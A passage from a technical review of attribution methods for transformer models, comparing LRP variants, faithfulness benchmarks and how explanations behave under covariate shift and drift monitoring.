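ALiBi, another encoding, adds a term to each attention score that depends on the distance $i - j$ between the query position $i$ and the key position $j$. PA-LRP first divides relevance between this term and the rest of the score, then divides the term's share between the two positions. Suppose $i = 10$, $j = 8$ and the distance term has relevance 1. The proportional rule gives position 10 a share of 10/2 = 5 and position 8 a share of −8/2 = −4, which sum to 1. Bakish and colleagues' formula omits the minus sign in the second share, which would give +4 and a total of 9.

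Even with the minus sign, the result depends on where the position numbering starts. If the text began at position 101, the positions would be 110 and 108. The distance would still be 2 and the attention score would be the same, but the shares would be 55 and −54.

#### Combining tokens and positions

Rotary encodings and ALiBi use position in every layer, so PA-LRP collects the position's relevance separately in each one. It then sums the positive entries for the token and its position across all layers and discards the negative ones. Bakish and colleagues do this so that negative relevance in one layer cannot cancel positive relevance from another.

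They prove that relevance is conserved before this last step, but it generally isn't afterwards. For example, adding an embedding entry of 0.8 to a position entry of −0.3 gives 0.5. If that sum has relevance 1, the two entries receive +1.6 and −0.6, but the final map shows 1.6 instead of their total of 1. The map also cannot mark a token or a position as evidence against the output, although AttnLRP's own scores can.

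### DynamicLRP: rules for operations

All these methods are difficult to use in practice because someone has to write them into each model. The AttnLRP software library covers a short list of model families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and BERT, and needs a modified copy of the code for each. Nishankar and colleagues found that a missing rule can also go unnoticed.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) proposes attaching the propagation rules to basic operations such as addition, multiplication and reshaping. Libraries that train neural networks record these operations in a computation graph, which they follow backward to compute gradients. The paper's program, DynamicLRP, follows the same graph and applies a relevance rule at each operation. A new type of layer therefore needs no new rule if all its operations already have one.

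The graph was built for gradients, and it doesn't always hold the numbers that LRP needs. For $c = a + b$, the derivative with respect to each input is 1, so PyTorch has no reason to store $a$ and $b$. LRP needs both to divide the relevance of $c$. DynamicLRP deals with this in four steps:

1. At the addition, it creates a placeholder, called a promise, that holds the relevance of $c$.
2. It continues down the graph towards the input and records each operation it passes, until it finds a step whose values the library did store.
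3. It recomputes $a$ and $b$ from those values by running the recorded operations forward.
4. It divides the relevance of $c$ and sends the shares down the recorded paths.

Residual connections complicate this because the stored values that a promise needs may lie beyond a step that cannot run until the promise is complete. In such cases, DynamicLRP searches past that step for the values before propagating relevance through it.

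Lee and Millan Arias wrote rules for 47 operations and checked them against the graphs of 15 models for text, images and sound. The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps. Of the 25 missing steps, 24 were a variant of one splitting operation in Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. A small set of rules can therefore cover almost every step of very different models, but this check doesn't measure how well each rule divides the relevance.

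Addition is a case in point. To explain promises, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing the relevance of a sum by absolute size:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|}\, R_c, \qquad R_b = \frac{|b|}{|a| + |b|}\, R_c$$

This rule conserves relevance and never produces extreme scores. But it gives both inputs the same sign, as in Bach and colleagues' counterexample, where "good" counted as evidence for a negative review. If a program uses the rule at residual connections, a branch that opposed the output will appear to support it.

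DynamicLRP can apply different rules to the same operation, so readers can't tell from the name alone how it produced a heatmap. In a comparison on a vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias set it up to resemble AttnLRP, but propagated relevance only through the product of attention weights and values, skipping the softmax. This treatment of attention is closer to CP-LRP. With these settings, DynamicLRP ran at 9.7 steps per second, compared with 6.0 for the AttnLRP library and 59.9 for gradient × input. It used 1.6 GB of memory, compared with 0.96 GB for AttnLRP, because it needs the whole computation graph.

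### The rule sets compared

| Method | What it conserves | What it ignores | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita, Sennrich and Titov | Total relevance by design, though Achtibat and colleagues dispute this for matrix products | Negative contributions | One backward pass; unstable when an attention score is near zero |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf's relevance with gradients | The total at each addition and matrix product, but not in the final map | Negative products of relevance and gradient | A relevance pass and a gradient pass |
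| CP-LRP | Relevance in attention and LayerNorm, apart from biases | Queries, keys and the softmax | No more than gradient × input |
| AttnLRP | Relevance in products and normalisation; in the softmax, only if the remainder counts | Position; relevance held by biases and the softmax's remainder is missing from the map | About one backward pass; γ needs tuning for vision transformers |
| PA-LRP | Tokens and positions together, until it removes negative scores | Negative scores in the final map | Similar to AttnLRP |
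| DynamicLRP | Depends on the rule chosen for each operation | Depends on the same choice; the vision test skipped the softmax | Grows like a backward pass; more memory than AttnLRP in the vision test |

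## Whether the propagated scores are faithful

Conservation fixes the total of the scores, but not how a method divides that total among the tokens. A map that gave the whole −0.3 of the three-token review to "service" would still conserve relevance. Researchers therefore have to check the scores against how the model behaves when the input changes, or on a task where they know which words should matter.

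### Restoring and removing tokens

Ali and colleagues tested CP-LRP on seven text datasets, one of molecules and one of handwritten digits. In the first test, they replaced every token in a text with an "unknown" marker, then restored the real tokens from highest score to lowest and recorded the probability of the correct class. A good explanation gives helpful tokens high scores, so they are restored early and the area under the curve is larger. In the second test, they removed tokens from the full text, starting with the smallest absolute scores, and recorded the squared change in the model's output. Here a smaller area is better, because removing unimportant tokens should change little.

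They also applied the attention rule and the LayerNorm rule separately. The table gives the results for two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2.

| Method | IMDB, restoring (higher is better) | SST-2, restoring | IMDB, removing (lower is better) | SST-2, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.673 | 0.664 | 2.16 | 3.97 |
| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 1.04 | 2.43 |
| Generic Attention Explainability | 0.872 | 0.821 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
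| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.87 | 2.10 |
| Attention rule only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.77 | 2.02 |
| LayerNorm rule only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.69 | 1.78 |
| Both rules (CP-LRP) | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.65 | 1.56 |

CP-LRP had the best result on all nine datasets in both tests. Most of its gain over gradient × input came from the LayerNorm rule. On SST-2, this rule alone raised the restoring score by 0.060, and adding the attention rule raised it by another 0.001. The attention rule alone did slightly worse than gradient × input on IMDB and on the molecules. AttnLRP treats LayerNorm's divisor in the same way, so this evidence supports both methods and is little help in deciding which handles attention better.

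These tests also provide little evidence about whether the scores have the right signs. The removal test orders tokens by absolute score, which discards the signs, and the restoring test uses the signs only to order tokens.

Ali and colleagues then used CP-LRP to look for bias in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, by collecting the scores of names in film reviews. Names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the prediction towards "positive", while "chan" and "castro" pushed it towards "negative". They see it as an advantage that the method needs no altered sentences, but swapping the names within the same sentences would have directly checked whether the scores were right.

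### AttnLRP on larger models

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods on a vision transformer and on LLaMA 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced parts of the input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A large area means the explanation separates important parts from unimportant ones.

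| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Generic Attention Explainability | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

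AttnLRP scored highest in every column, but for different reasons. On the vision transformer, the γ-rule raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP, which also used the γ-rule, scored only 0.13 higher. Nearly all of AttnLRP's advantage over the original CP-LRP therefore came from a rule that either method can use. Neither method used the γ-rule on LLaMA 2, so the gap there is stronger evidence for AttnLRP.

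Achtibat and colleagues also tested two models on questions about a passage and checked whether the highest-scoring token lay inside the marked answer. For Flan-T5-XL, it did in 94% of cases with AttnLRP and 91% with CP-LRP. For Mixtral 8x7B, the figures were 96% and 50%. The gap is much larger on Mixtral, probably mainly because of components other than the attention softmax. Mixtral uses another softmax to choose among several sub-networks, called experts, and its feed-forward networks contain further non-linear steps. Achtibat and colleagues also link AttnLRP's larger gains to such components.

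This test also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the model may have used other parts of the passage to find the answer. Achtibat and colleagues accept that the marked answer isn't an entirely accurate record of what the model used.

### Finding the subject of a verb

In subject-verb agreement, one word should clearly matter. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the verb has to agree with "keys". *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* built a benchmark of about 29,000 such cases from real text. Its contrastive explanations account for the difference between the logit of the verb form the model predicted and the logit of the opposite form, singular or plural. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens when the model chose the right form.

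| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |

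ALTI-Logit treats the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants, as CP-LRP does, but doesn't trace the output of feed-forward networks back to earlier tokens. It was the best method on GPT-2 and the worst of the three decomposition methods on the larger Llama model. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2. The paper could not explain these differences, since the models share most of their components. A result for one family of models is therefore weak evidence about another.

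The benchmark also included a test of the scores' signs. The subject's score counted as correct if it was positive, and any other token's score counted as correct if it was zero or negative. Both LRP methods did worse than random scores, which were right half the time. The paper concludes that the measure is unsuitable, which seems right, because in "these old keys are", the word "these" is also plural, so a positive score for it is not an error. The test therefore doesn't show whether the signs were correct.

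The reference answers can be wrong as well. An earlier version of this test treated the first subject in a sentence as the right answer, even when the verb belonged to a later one. After the correction, the paper reports a mean reciprocal rank (1 if the subject always ranks first, 0.5 if it always ranks second) of 0.81 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 Small, up from about 0.60.

### What the position scores add

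Bakish and colleagues report that PA-LRP, which also assigns relevance to positions, improves on AttnLRP. For LLaMA 2 on IMDB, the area in the restoring test rose from 0.779 to 0.796, and the squared error fell from 7.63 to 6.52. With LLaMA 3 8B, which they did not fine-tune, the area rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions but only from 0.559 to 0.562 when the model predicted the next word.

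On the DeiT vision transformers, PA-LRP did better in all six comparisons that removed the least relevant patches first, but worse in three of the six that removed the most relevant patches first.

Their largest claim, a 51% fall in squared error on the small model Tiny-LLaMA, matches the variant that uses only the position scores. For the full method, the error in the table falls from 8.07 to 4.92, or 39%. In the test that removes tokens instead of restoring them, the full method's error is slightly higher than AttnLRP's (4.08 against 4.03).

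Position may not be responsible for the gains. When Bakish and colleagues switched off the separate collection of positive scores in each layer, the area for LLaMA 2 fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. The position scores for rotary encodings also ignore the angle of rotation. The gains may therefore come from counting queries and keys layer by layer and discarding negative scores. Applying the same procedure to AttnLRP, without any position rules, would help separate the two explanations.

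### Two networks, one function, different scores

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* proves that AttnLRP's equal split of products violates implementation invariance. This is the requirement that if two networks give the same output for every input, an explanation of the function they compute should be the same for both. In the previous section's example, 2 × 3 × 4, the shares depend on which pair the program multiplies first.

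The same thing can shift relevance from one token to another. Suppose CLS attends to a single word through linear attention, which has no softmax. The output is $qkv$, where the query $q$ comes from CLS and the key $k$ and value $v$ come from the word. With $q = 1$, $k = 2$ and $v = 3$, the output is 6.

| Order of multiplication | Relevance of CLS | Relevance of the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
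| $(q \times k) \times v$ | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| $q \times (k \times v)$ | 3 | 3 | 6 |

In the first row, the value gets half of the relevance, and the query and key get a quarter each. In the second, the query gets half. Both rows conserve relevance exactly, but the word appears three times as important as CLS in the first and equally important in the second.

The paper measures the effect on real images using two linear-attention networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks have the same weights but different orders of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and their correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one order and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both networks because it depends only on the function. But its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so passing the invariance test doesn't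 guarantee a good explanation.

The softmax in standard attention prevents this reordering, but AttnLRP can still break the requirement. As in the previous section, adding a constant to every attention score can change AttnLRP's map without changing the model's output. CP-LRP passes that test but isn't guaranteed to meet the requirement in general. Earlier research showed that LRP can give different scores to equivalent networks whose ReLUs are arranged differently.

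Someone who explains one model with one program will never see the discrepancy. It matters when they read the scores as facts about the function or compare the maps of two models, because some of the difference between the maps may come only from how the same calculation was coded in each program.

### Skipping the softmax

The second part of the paper compares AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT models that classify film reviews. It measures how closely each method's relevance map agrees with leave-one-out, and the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first.

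| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP. On IMDB, both methods' correlations with leave-one-out were low and almost the same. The paper suggests that longer texts contain more features that depend on one another.

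To locate the problem, the researchers ran AttnLRP with the softmax path skipped in only some layers. On SST, skipping it only in layer 10 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest gain from any single layer. Skipping it in the last six of the twelve layers gave 0.55, slightly more than the 0.52 from skipping it everywhere. The paper concludes that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and late layers. The IMDB results support this only for the middle layers. Skipping the path in the first seven to nine layers gave the best correlation, 0.30, but skipping it only in the last two lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

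The paper suggests two causes. One is that softmax gives equal weights by default, which may lead a method to credit tokens that provide no evidence. AttnLRP's softmax rule already guards against the simplest case, in which every attention score is zero. The other, more serious cause is that the rule uses a derivative, which describes very small changes, whereas removing a token is a large change.

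The one-head model shows where the two part ways. With $p_i$ for the attention weight, $s_i$ for the attention score before the softmax, $r_i$ for the readout value and $f$ for the model's output, the relevance that AttnLRP gives to an attention score and the leave-one-out effect of the token are

$$R(s_i) = \tfrac12\, s_i\, p_i\,(r_i - f), \qquad f - f_{\text{without } i} = \frac{1}{1 - p_i}\, p_i\,(r_i - f)$$

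Leave-one-out and AttnLRP's softmax path both contain $p_i (r_i - f)$, which is positive when giving the token more attention would raise the output. Leave-one-out multiplies this term by a number that is always above one. AttnLRP multiplies it by half the attention score, which can be negative. Adding the same constant to every attention score can also change AttnLRP's multiplier without affecting the output. The softmax path therefore contains useful information but can give it the wrong size or sign. CP-LRP avoids this problem by leaving out the whole term, so its score is $p_i r_i$.

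CP-LRP has a drawback too, because it gives a word no credit for influencing where a head attends, as the first word does in "Service? Good food, horrible service". This is the best argument for AttnLRP's approach, but film reviews seldom test it, because the classifier's task is the same for every text. A model that has to match a verb with its subject depends more on attending to the right word, which may be why AttnLRP did better on that task with BERT and Llama. But it did worse with GPT-2, so the task can't fully explain the difference.

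### Whether leave-one-out is the right reference

Leave-one-out satisfies implementation invariance, since it uses only the model's outputs. Its scores are also easy to interpret, because each one measures how the output changes without that token. But when features interact, the scores can measure something other than what the reader wants to know. Masking a token can also create an unusual input, which the next section discusses.

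In the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, removing any factor by setting it to zero lowers the result by 24, so the three leave-one-out scores add up to 72, three times the output. When words repeat, the scores can instead add up to less than the output. Suppose a review consists of "good good" and the one-head model, without position vectors, gives each word an attention weight of 0.5 and a readout value of +2, for an output of +2. Removing either word leaves the other with all the attention, so the output is still +2 and both leave-one-out scores are zero. CP-LRP gives each word +1, which is more useful to a reader who wants to know where the +2 came from.

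The table for BERT shows a related weakness. On IMDB, leave-one-out had a removal gap of 3.14, less than half that of either LRP method. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one token, but this test removes many. The test also removed tokens in blocks of 16, which may have further disadvantaged single-token scores. On SST, where the test removed tokens one at a time, leave-one-out scored about the same as CP-LRP and slightly below AttnLRP.

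CP-LRP's closer agreement with leave-one-out on SST is therefore good evidence that it better predicts the effect of removing one word in that model. But AttnLRP had the larger removal gap on the same dataset, so the agreement doesn't show that CP-LRP explains every prediction more faithfully.

### Why no list of scores can fully describe a transformer

Readers often treat the model as additive, taking a score of +0.6 to mean that the output would fall by 0.6 without the word. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* proves that a transformer without position vectors can't be additive unless its output is constant or depends only on the first token. This holds even if a word's score is allowed to depend on its place in the text.

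The proof relies on the averaging described earlier, which makes one attention layer give the same result for one copy of a word as for several. Adding layers doesn't change this, because every position holds the same vector after the first layer, so the next layer again averages identical vectors.

Position vectors weaken the proof, because a model can use them to work out how long a text is. The paper argues that the feed-forward network would then have to undo the softmax for a vast number of possible texts, which a network of reasonable size could not learn. It reports tests of this on BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models with their usual position vectors, trained on data from an additive model with a ten-word vocabulary. Given more and more copies of "perfect", the trained transformers produced almost constant outputs, whereas simple fully connected networks learned the additive pattern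 well.

"Not good" shows what this means for a heatmap. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0 to an empty text, +2 to "good", −0.2 to "not" and −1.5 to "not good". There are at least three reasonable ways to score the two words:

| Definition | "not" | "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the word on its own | −0.2 | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| Leave-one-out in "not good" | −3.5 | −1.3 | −4.8 |
| Shapley value (average over both orders) | −1.85 | +0.35 | −1.5 |

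"Good" raises the score by itself, lowers it after "not", and has a small positive effect on average. Each answer is correct under its own definition, though only the Shapley values conserve the output. No pair of numbers, one for each word, can reproduce all four outputs, because the words interact: the score of "not good" is 3.3 lower than the sum of their separate effects. This interaction is not visible in a map that colors "good" pale green, even if the map's total is right.

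The paper's remedy is SLALOM, a simplified model that gives each word two numbers, a value and an importance. The value is the word's effect when it appears alone, and the importance determines how much weight it gets beside other words. The prediction is the average of the values, weighted by a softmax over the importances. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

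SLALOM can account for repeated words, but not for negation such as "not good". It scores a phrase with a weighted average of its words' values, which always lies between the smallest and largest value. If "not" has a value of −0.2 and "good" has a value of +2, the phrase can't score −1.5. Changing the value of "not" to −2 would allow that score, but "not bad" would then be negative too. Explaining negation requires a score for the combination of words, or an account of how the model combines them in its earlier layers.

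Scores for single tokens can still be useful for ranking. When words were deleted from IMDB reviews in order of their scores, the average result over three models was 0.032 for the best version of SLALOM, 0.032 for SHAP and 0.041 for LRP, where lower is better. Integrated gradients did much worse, at 0.502. Predicting the exact output after removing up to ten random tokens was a harder test, and SLALOM's error was up to 70% lower than its closest competitor's. One version of SLALOM is fitted to outputs after such removals, whereas LRP uses only the original text. A reader can therefore use LRP scores to choose which words to examine, but has to change those words together to find their combined effect.

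## What covariate shift does to an explanation

Researchers usually test faithfulness on inputs from the same source as the training data. After deployment, a model may receive different inputs, such as reviews from a new website or photographs taken at dusk. If its explanations look different on these inputs, people call them unstable, but "unstable" can mean three things. The scores may change because the model now computes something different. The scores may describe the model less accurately than before. The method may also compare each input with an average that no longer matches the data.

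### Scores that change with the computation

Covariate shift leaves the model's weights alone, but new inputs can lead the same weights to compute something different. Suppose that reviews from a new website double every attention score in the three-token example. The softmax then favours "horrible" even more:

| Token | Attention weight before | Attention weight after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
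|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.60 | +0.39 |
| horrible | 0.60 | 0.78 | −0.90 | −1.17 |
| service | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.30 | −0.78 |

The explanation has changed but is still correct, because the contributions add up to the model's new output. In the altered review, where "good" has a readout value of +4, the doubling reverses the label. The contribution of "good" falls from +1.2 to +0.78 and that of "horrible" falls from −0.9 to −1.17, so the output falls from +0.3 to −0.39. An explanation that stayed the same would be wrong here. A low correlation between old and new scores therefore doesn't show that an explanation method has failed.

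### An outdated reference point

Some methods explain how an input differs from an average. For a linear model with independent features, Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, gives the Shapley value of a feature as

$$\phi_i = a_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's coefficient, $x_i$ is its value and $\mu_i$ is its average in the reference data. Suppose a model predicts taxi fares at 2 dollars per kilometre plus a fixed charge, and the average trip in the training data was 5 km. A trip of 6 km gets an attribution of +2 for distance. If trips later average 8 km, the same trip should get −4 relative to current trips, but a program that still uses the old average reports +2. The model and the trip are the same in both cases.

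A change in correlations can also make an average outdated. The observational version of the Shapley value fills in missing features with their expected values given the known features. Take the model $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the input (2, 0). If the features are unrelated, their attributions are 2 and 0. If their correlation rises to 0.5, the expected value of $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 2 becomes 1. The actual value is 0, so the attributions become 2.5 and −0.5. The interventional version ignores correlations between known and missing features, so it would still give 2 and 0.

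More than one reference can be right. In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) explained a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of death. His age and sex mattered most when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. They recommend grouping people by features they can't change, such as age and sex, and comparing each person with their own group. Attention maps, gradient × input and LRP don't use an average from the data, so their reference can't become outdated when the data shift.

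### Why explanations can become less faithful

An explanation can match all of a model's decisions on the training data and still be wrong about how the model makes them, and covariate shift can expose the error. Suppose a bank's model approves loans by income alone, and in the training data the applicants with high incomes are the same ones who have large homes. An explanation that attributes the approvals to large homes matches every decision. In a city where even high earners live in small flats, the model still approves them, but the explanation predicts rejection. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) uses an abstract version of this example to show why a perfect match on the original data is not enough.

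This problem mainly affects methods that explain a model by building a simpler one to imitate it. Gradient methods use the model itself, but a shift can move inputs into regions where the derivative poorly predicts the effect of larger changes. The table tracks the word "horrible" as the attention scores grow. The derivative measures how fast the output changes as the word's attention score rises.

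| Attention scores | Weight of "horrible" | Its contribution | Derivative | Effect of the word, measured by deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | −0.90 | −0.72 | −1.80 |
| Doubled | 0.78 | −1.17 | −0.56 | −2.58 |
| Four times as large | 0.94 | −1.41 | −0.19 | −3.27 |

With the largest scores, "horrible" has almost all the attention, so raising its score slightly can add very little more. The derivative has fallen to about a quarter of what it was, although deleting the word now has nearly twice the effect. Methods that send gradients through the softmax use this derivative. CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed, so it returns the contributions in the third column. Gradient × input miscounts relevance in attention because of a covariance term, which also depends on the inputs, so that error can grow or shrink under a shift.

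### Different explanations from equally accurate models

Explanations can also differ when the data hasn't changed. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model for each task with the same data and settings. They changed only the random seed, which controlled the order of the training examples, which neurons were switched off during training and the starting weights of the final classifier. They kept models with statistically indistinguishable accuracy and texts on which all of these models agreed, then explained the predictions with LRP. To measure stability, they correlated each model's relevance scores with the average scores of the others.

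In the simplest task, the models sorted ten-word sentences by whether they contained "John" or "James". All the models were perfectly accurate, and the explanations were almost identical, with high relevance only on the name. Shuffling the words in the training and test sentences made the explanations slightly less stable.

Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words, so only the presence or absence of "John" determined the class. The models were still perfectly accurate, but for sentences without "John", the correlation between a model's explanation and the average explanation fell to about 0.7. LRP can assign relevance only to words in the text, and here the evidence was a missing word. Two individual models probably agree with each other even less, since the average smooths out their differences. If each explanation were a shared pattern plus independent noise, a correlation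 of 0.7 with the average would mean a correlation of about 0.5 between two models.

Stability also differed between real tasks. The researchers compared a classifier that separates astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts with one that separates news reports from opinion articles. They suspect that explanations vary more when a task has fewer telltale words, though the texts also differed in length and language.

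Explanations with a low correlation can still be faithful, because each may correctly describe its own model. But when someone retrains a model on new data and compares the heatmaps, some of the difference may come from the seed, so a fair comparison also needs several models trained on the old data with different seeds.

### Explanations that allow for a shift

Lakkaraju and colleagues define a robust explanation by how well it matches the model under the worst shift in a chosen set. Let $B$ be the model, $E$ a simpler model that serves as the explanation, and $\ell$ a penalty for each disagreement between them. If the original inputs have distribution $p$, a shift $\delta$ moves every input by the same amount and gives the distribution $p_\delta(x) = p(x - \delta)$. The robust explanation is

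$$\hat E = \arg\min_E \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\delta}\big[\ell(E(x), B(x))\big]$$

The inner part finds the shift in the set $\Delta$ that causes the most disagreement. The outer part chooses the explanation whose worst-case disagreement is smallest. In the loan example, the income rule and the home-size rule both match every decision on the original data, so ordinary fitting cannot distinguish between them. If every home shrinks while incomes stay the same, only the income rule still matches the model.

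The set $\Delta$ has two limits:

$$\sum_i |\delta_i| \le s_0, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every feature } i$$

The allowed shifts make small changes to a few features. The definition applies the same shift to every input in the dataset, which leaves correlations intact. The ROPE method optimises a stricter version that shifts each input separately in its own worst direction. For numerical outputs, this guarantees that if the average worst-case error is at most $\varepsilon$, an allowed change to one feature changes the outputs of the model and the explanation by amounts that differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average. The guarantee does not cover shifts outside the allowed set.

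Lakkaraju and colleagues tested explanations under covariate shift using records of bail, school performance and diabetes. They built explanations from one state, school district or county and applied them to another. Fidelity, the share of the model's decisions that an explanation reproduces, fell by 12% to 19% for LIME and SHAP but by at most 7.3% for ROPE. On the bail data, LIME fell from 0.79 to 0.64, while a version of ROPE with several local models fell from 0.79 to 0.74. On the school data, the simplest version of ROPE lost no fidelity but started at only 0.57, so a small drop doesn't by itself show that an explanation is faithful.

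These results apply to reused explanations. Lakkaraju and colleagues took a fixed set of LIME and SHAP explanations from the original data and applied the nearest one to each new person. They did not test how accurate LIME and SHAP are when rerun on each new input.

### A change of units in a health survey

Even a correct explanation of a prediction can fail to reveal a serious data error. Chen and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted tree model to predict deaths using 1999 to 2008 data from a large American health survey, then tested it on data from 2009 to 2014. In the 2011 to 2014 records, they deliberately changed body weight from kilograms to pounds, so a weight of 70 kg appeared as 154.

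The attributions for weight moved but kept the same general shape as in the training data. This is reasonable for an explanation of the output, since the model responds to a recorded weight of 154 in the same way whatever the unit. Chen and colleagues note that the error would be hard to spot without colouring the points by survey year.

They then explained the model's loss, which measures how wrong each prediction is. Weight now added heavily to the loss among people who died, so the faulty records stood out in that group but not among survivors. The model had learned that higher weights went with a lower risk of death, so the false weights made it more confident that people would survive. For example, if the error lowers a predicted risk of death from 0.4 to 0.1, the usual logarithmic loss rises from 0.92 to 2.30 for someone who died but falls from 0.51 to 0.11 for someone who survived.

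Chen and colleagues call this a simulated covariate shift, but it doesn't fit the strict definition because the relation between recorded weight and the outcome also changed. A recorded weight of 154 now meant a person of 70 kg. Their second example used the survey's real changes over time. Blood lead's attributions to the output looked similar in the training and test data, but its attributions to the loss were much higher in the test data.

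Loss attributions need the true outcomes, which may arrive years after the predictions. In *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts* (2020), Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues instead train a second network to estimate the loss, but its estimates can also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

### Monitoring a model through its attributions

Without outcomes, a monitoring system can still compare the attributions on new data with those on old data. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, call a difference between the two distributions an explanation shift. Their detector works as follows:

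1. Compute attributions for held-out data from the original source and for the new data.
2. Label each set of attributions "old" or "new", and train a simple classifier to tell them apart.
3. Test the classifier on attributions it has not seen. An AUC (a measure of how well it separates the groups) near 0.5 means that it is guessing, so the detector reports no shift.
4. If the AUC is higher, use the classifier's coefficients to find which features changed.

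Monitoring attributions can reveal changes that leave the predictions looking normal. Suppose the model is $f = x_1 + x_2$. In the training data, $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and in the new data, the two ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution as before. But relative to the old averages, the attributions for $x_1$ move from between −0.5 and +0.5 to between +0.5 and +1.5, and those for $x_2$ move down by the same amount. The detector needs to keep the old averages, because if it updated them, both features would again have attributions between −0.5 and +0.5, and the attributions would no longer show the shift.

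Attributions can also reveal a change in how features relate to each other. In one simulation, Mougan and colleagues raised the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.2 without changing either feature's own distribution. Tests on each feature separately did not detect the change, but the attributions differed clearly. When the researchers shifted a feature that the model did not use, the attributions stayed the same, which avoids a false alarm. They report that monitoring the model's predictions also handled both cases correctly. The clearer advantage of attributions is that they identify the features involved.

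Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether people commute for more than 20 minutes, then applied it to data from 2018. The 2018 data from California looked most like the original data, and the data from Puerto Rico looked least like it. Citizenship status contributed most to the difference for Puerto Rico.

The detector can't show whether the predictions have become less accurate. Mougan Navarro's thesis shows that it also misses concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If the inputs keep the same distribution, so do the attributions of a fixed model, even if every correct label has changed. The model must stay fixed because retraining it with another seed can also change the attributions. Mougan and colleagues tested the method on tabular data and left open whether it would work for text and images. *ShapShift* (2026)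 addresses a related question, which subgroup changes caused a rise or fall in the average prediction. In its loan example, average approvals rose mainly because the new data had fewer working people earning under $50,000.

### Removal tests create a shift of their own

Most of the faithfulness tests described so far remove or mask parts of the input, so the model's confidence may fall only because the altered text is unlike its training data. These tests can therefore make an explanation look better or worse than it is.

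In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) credit this concern to Hooker and colleagues but find it incomplete. They argue that the cause of the fall is clear for one trained model, because changing the words changed the output. They object instead that the result can depend on things the model never learned from the data.

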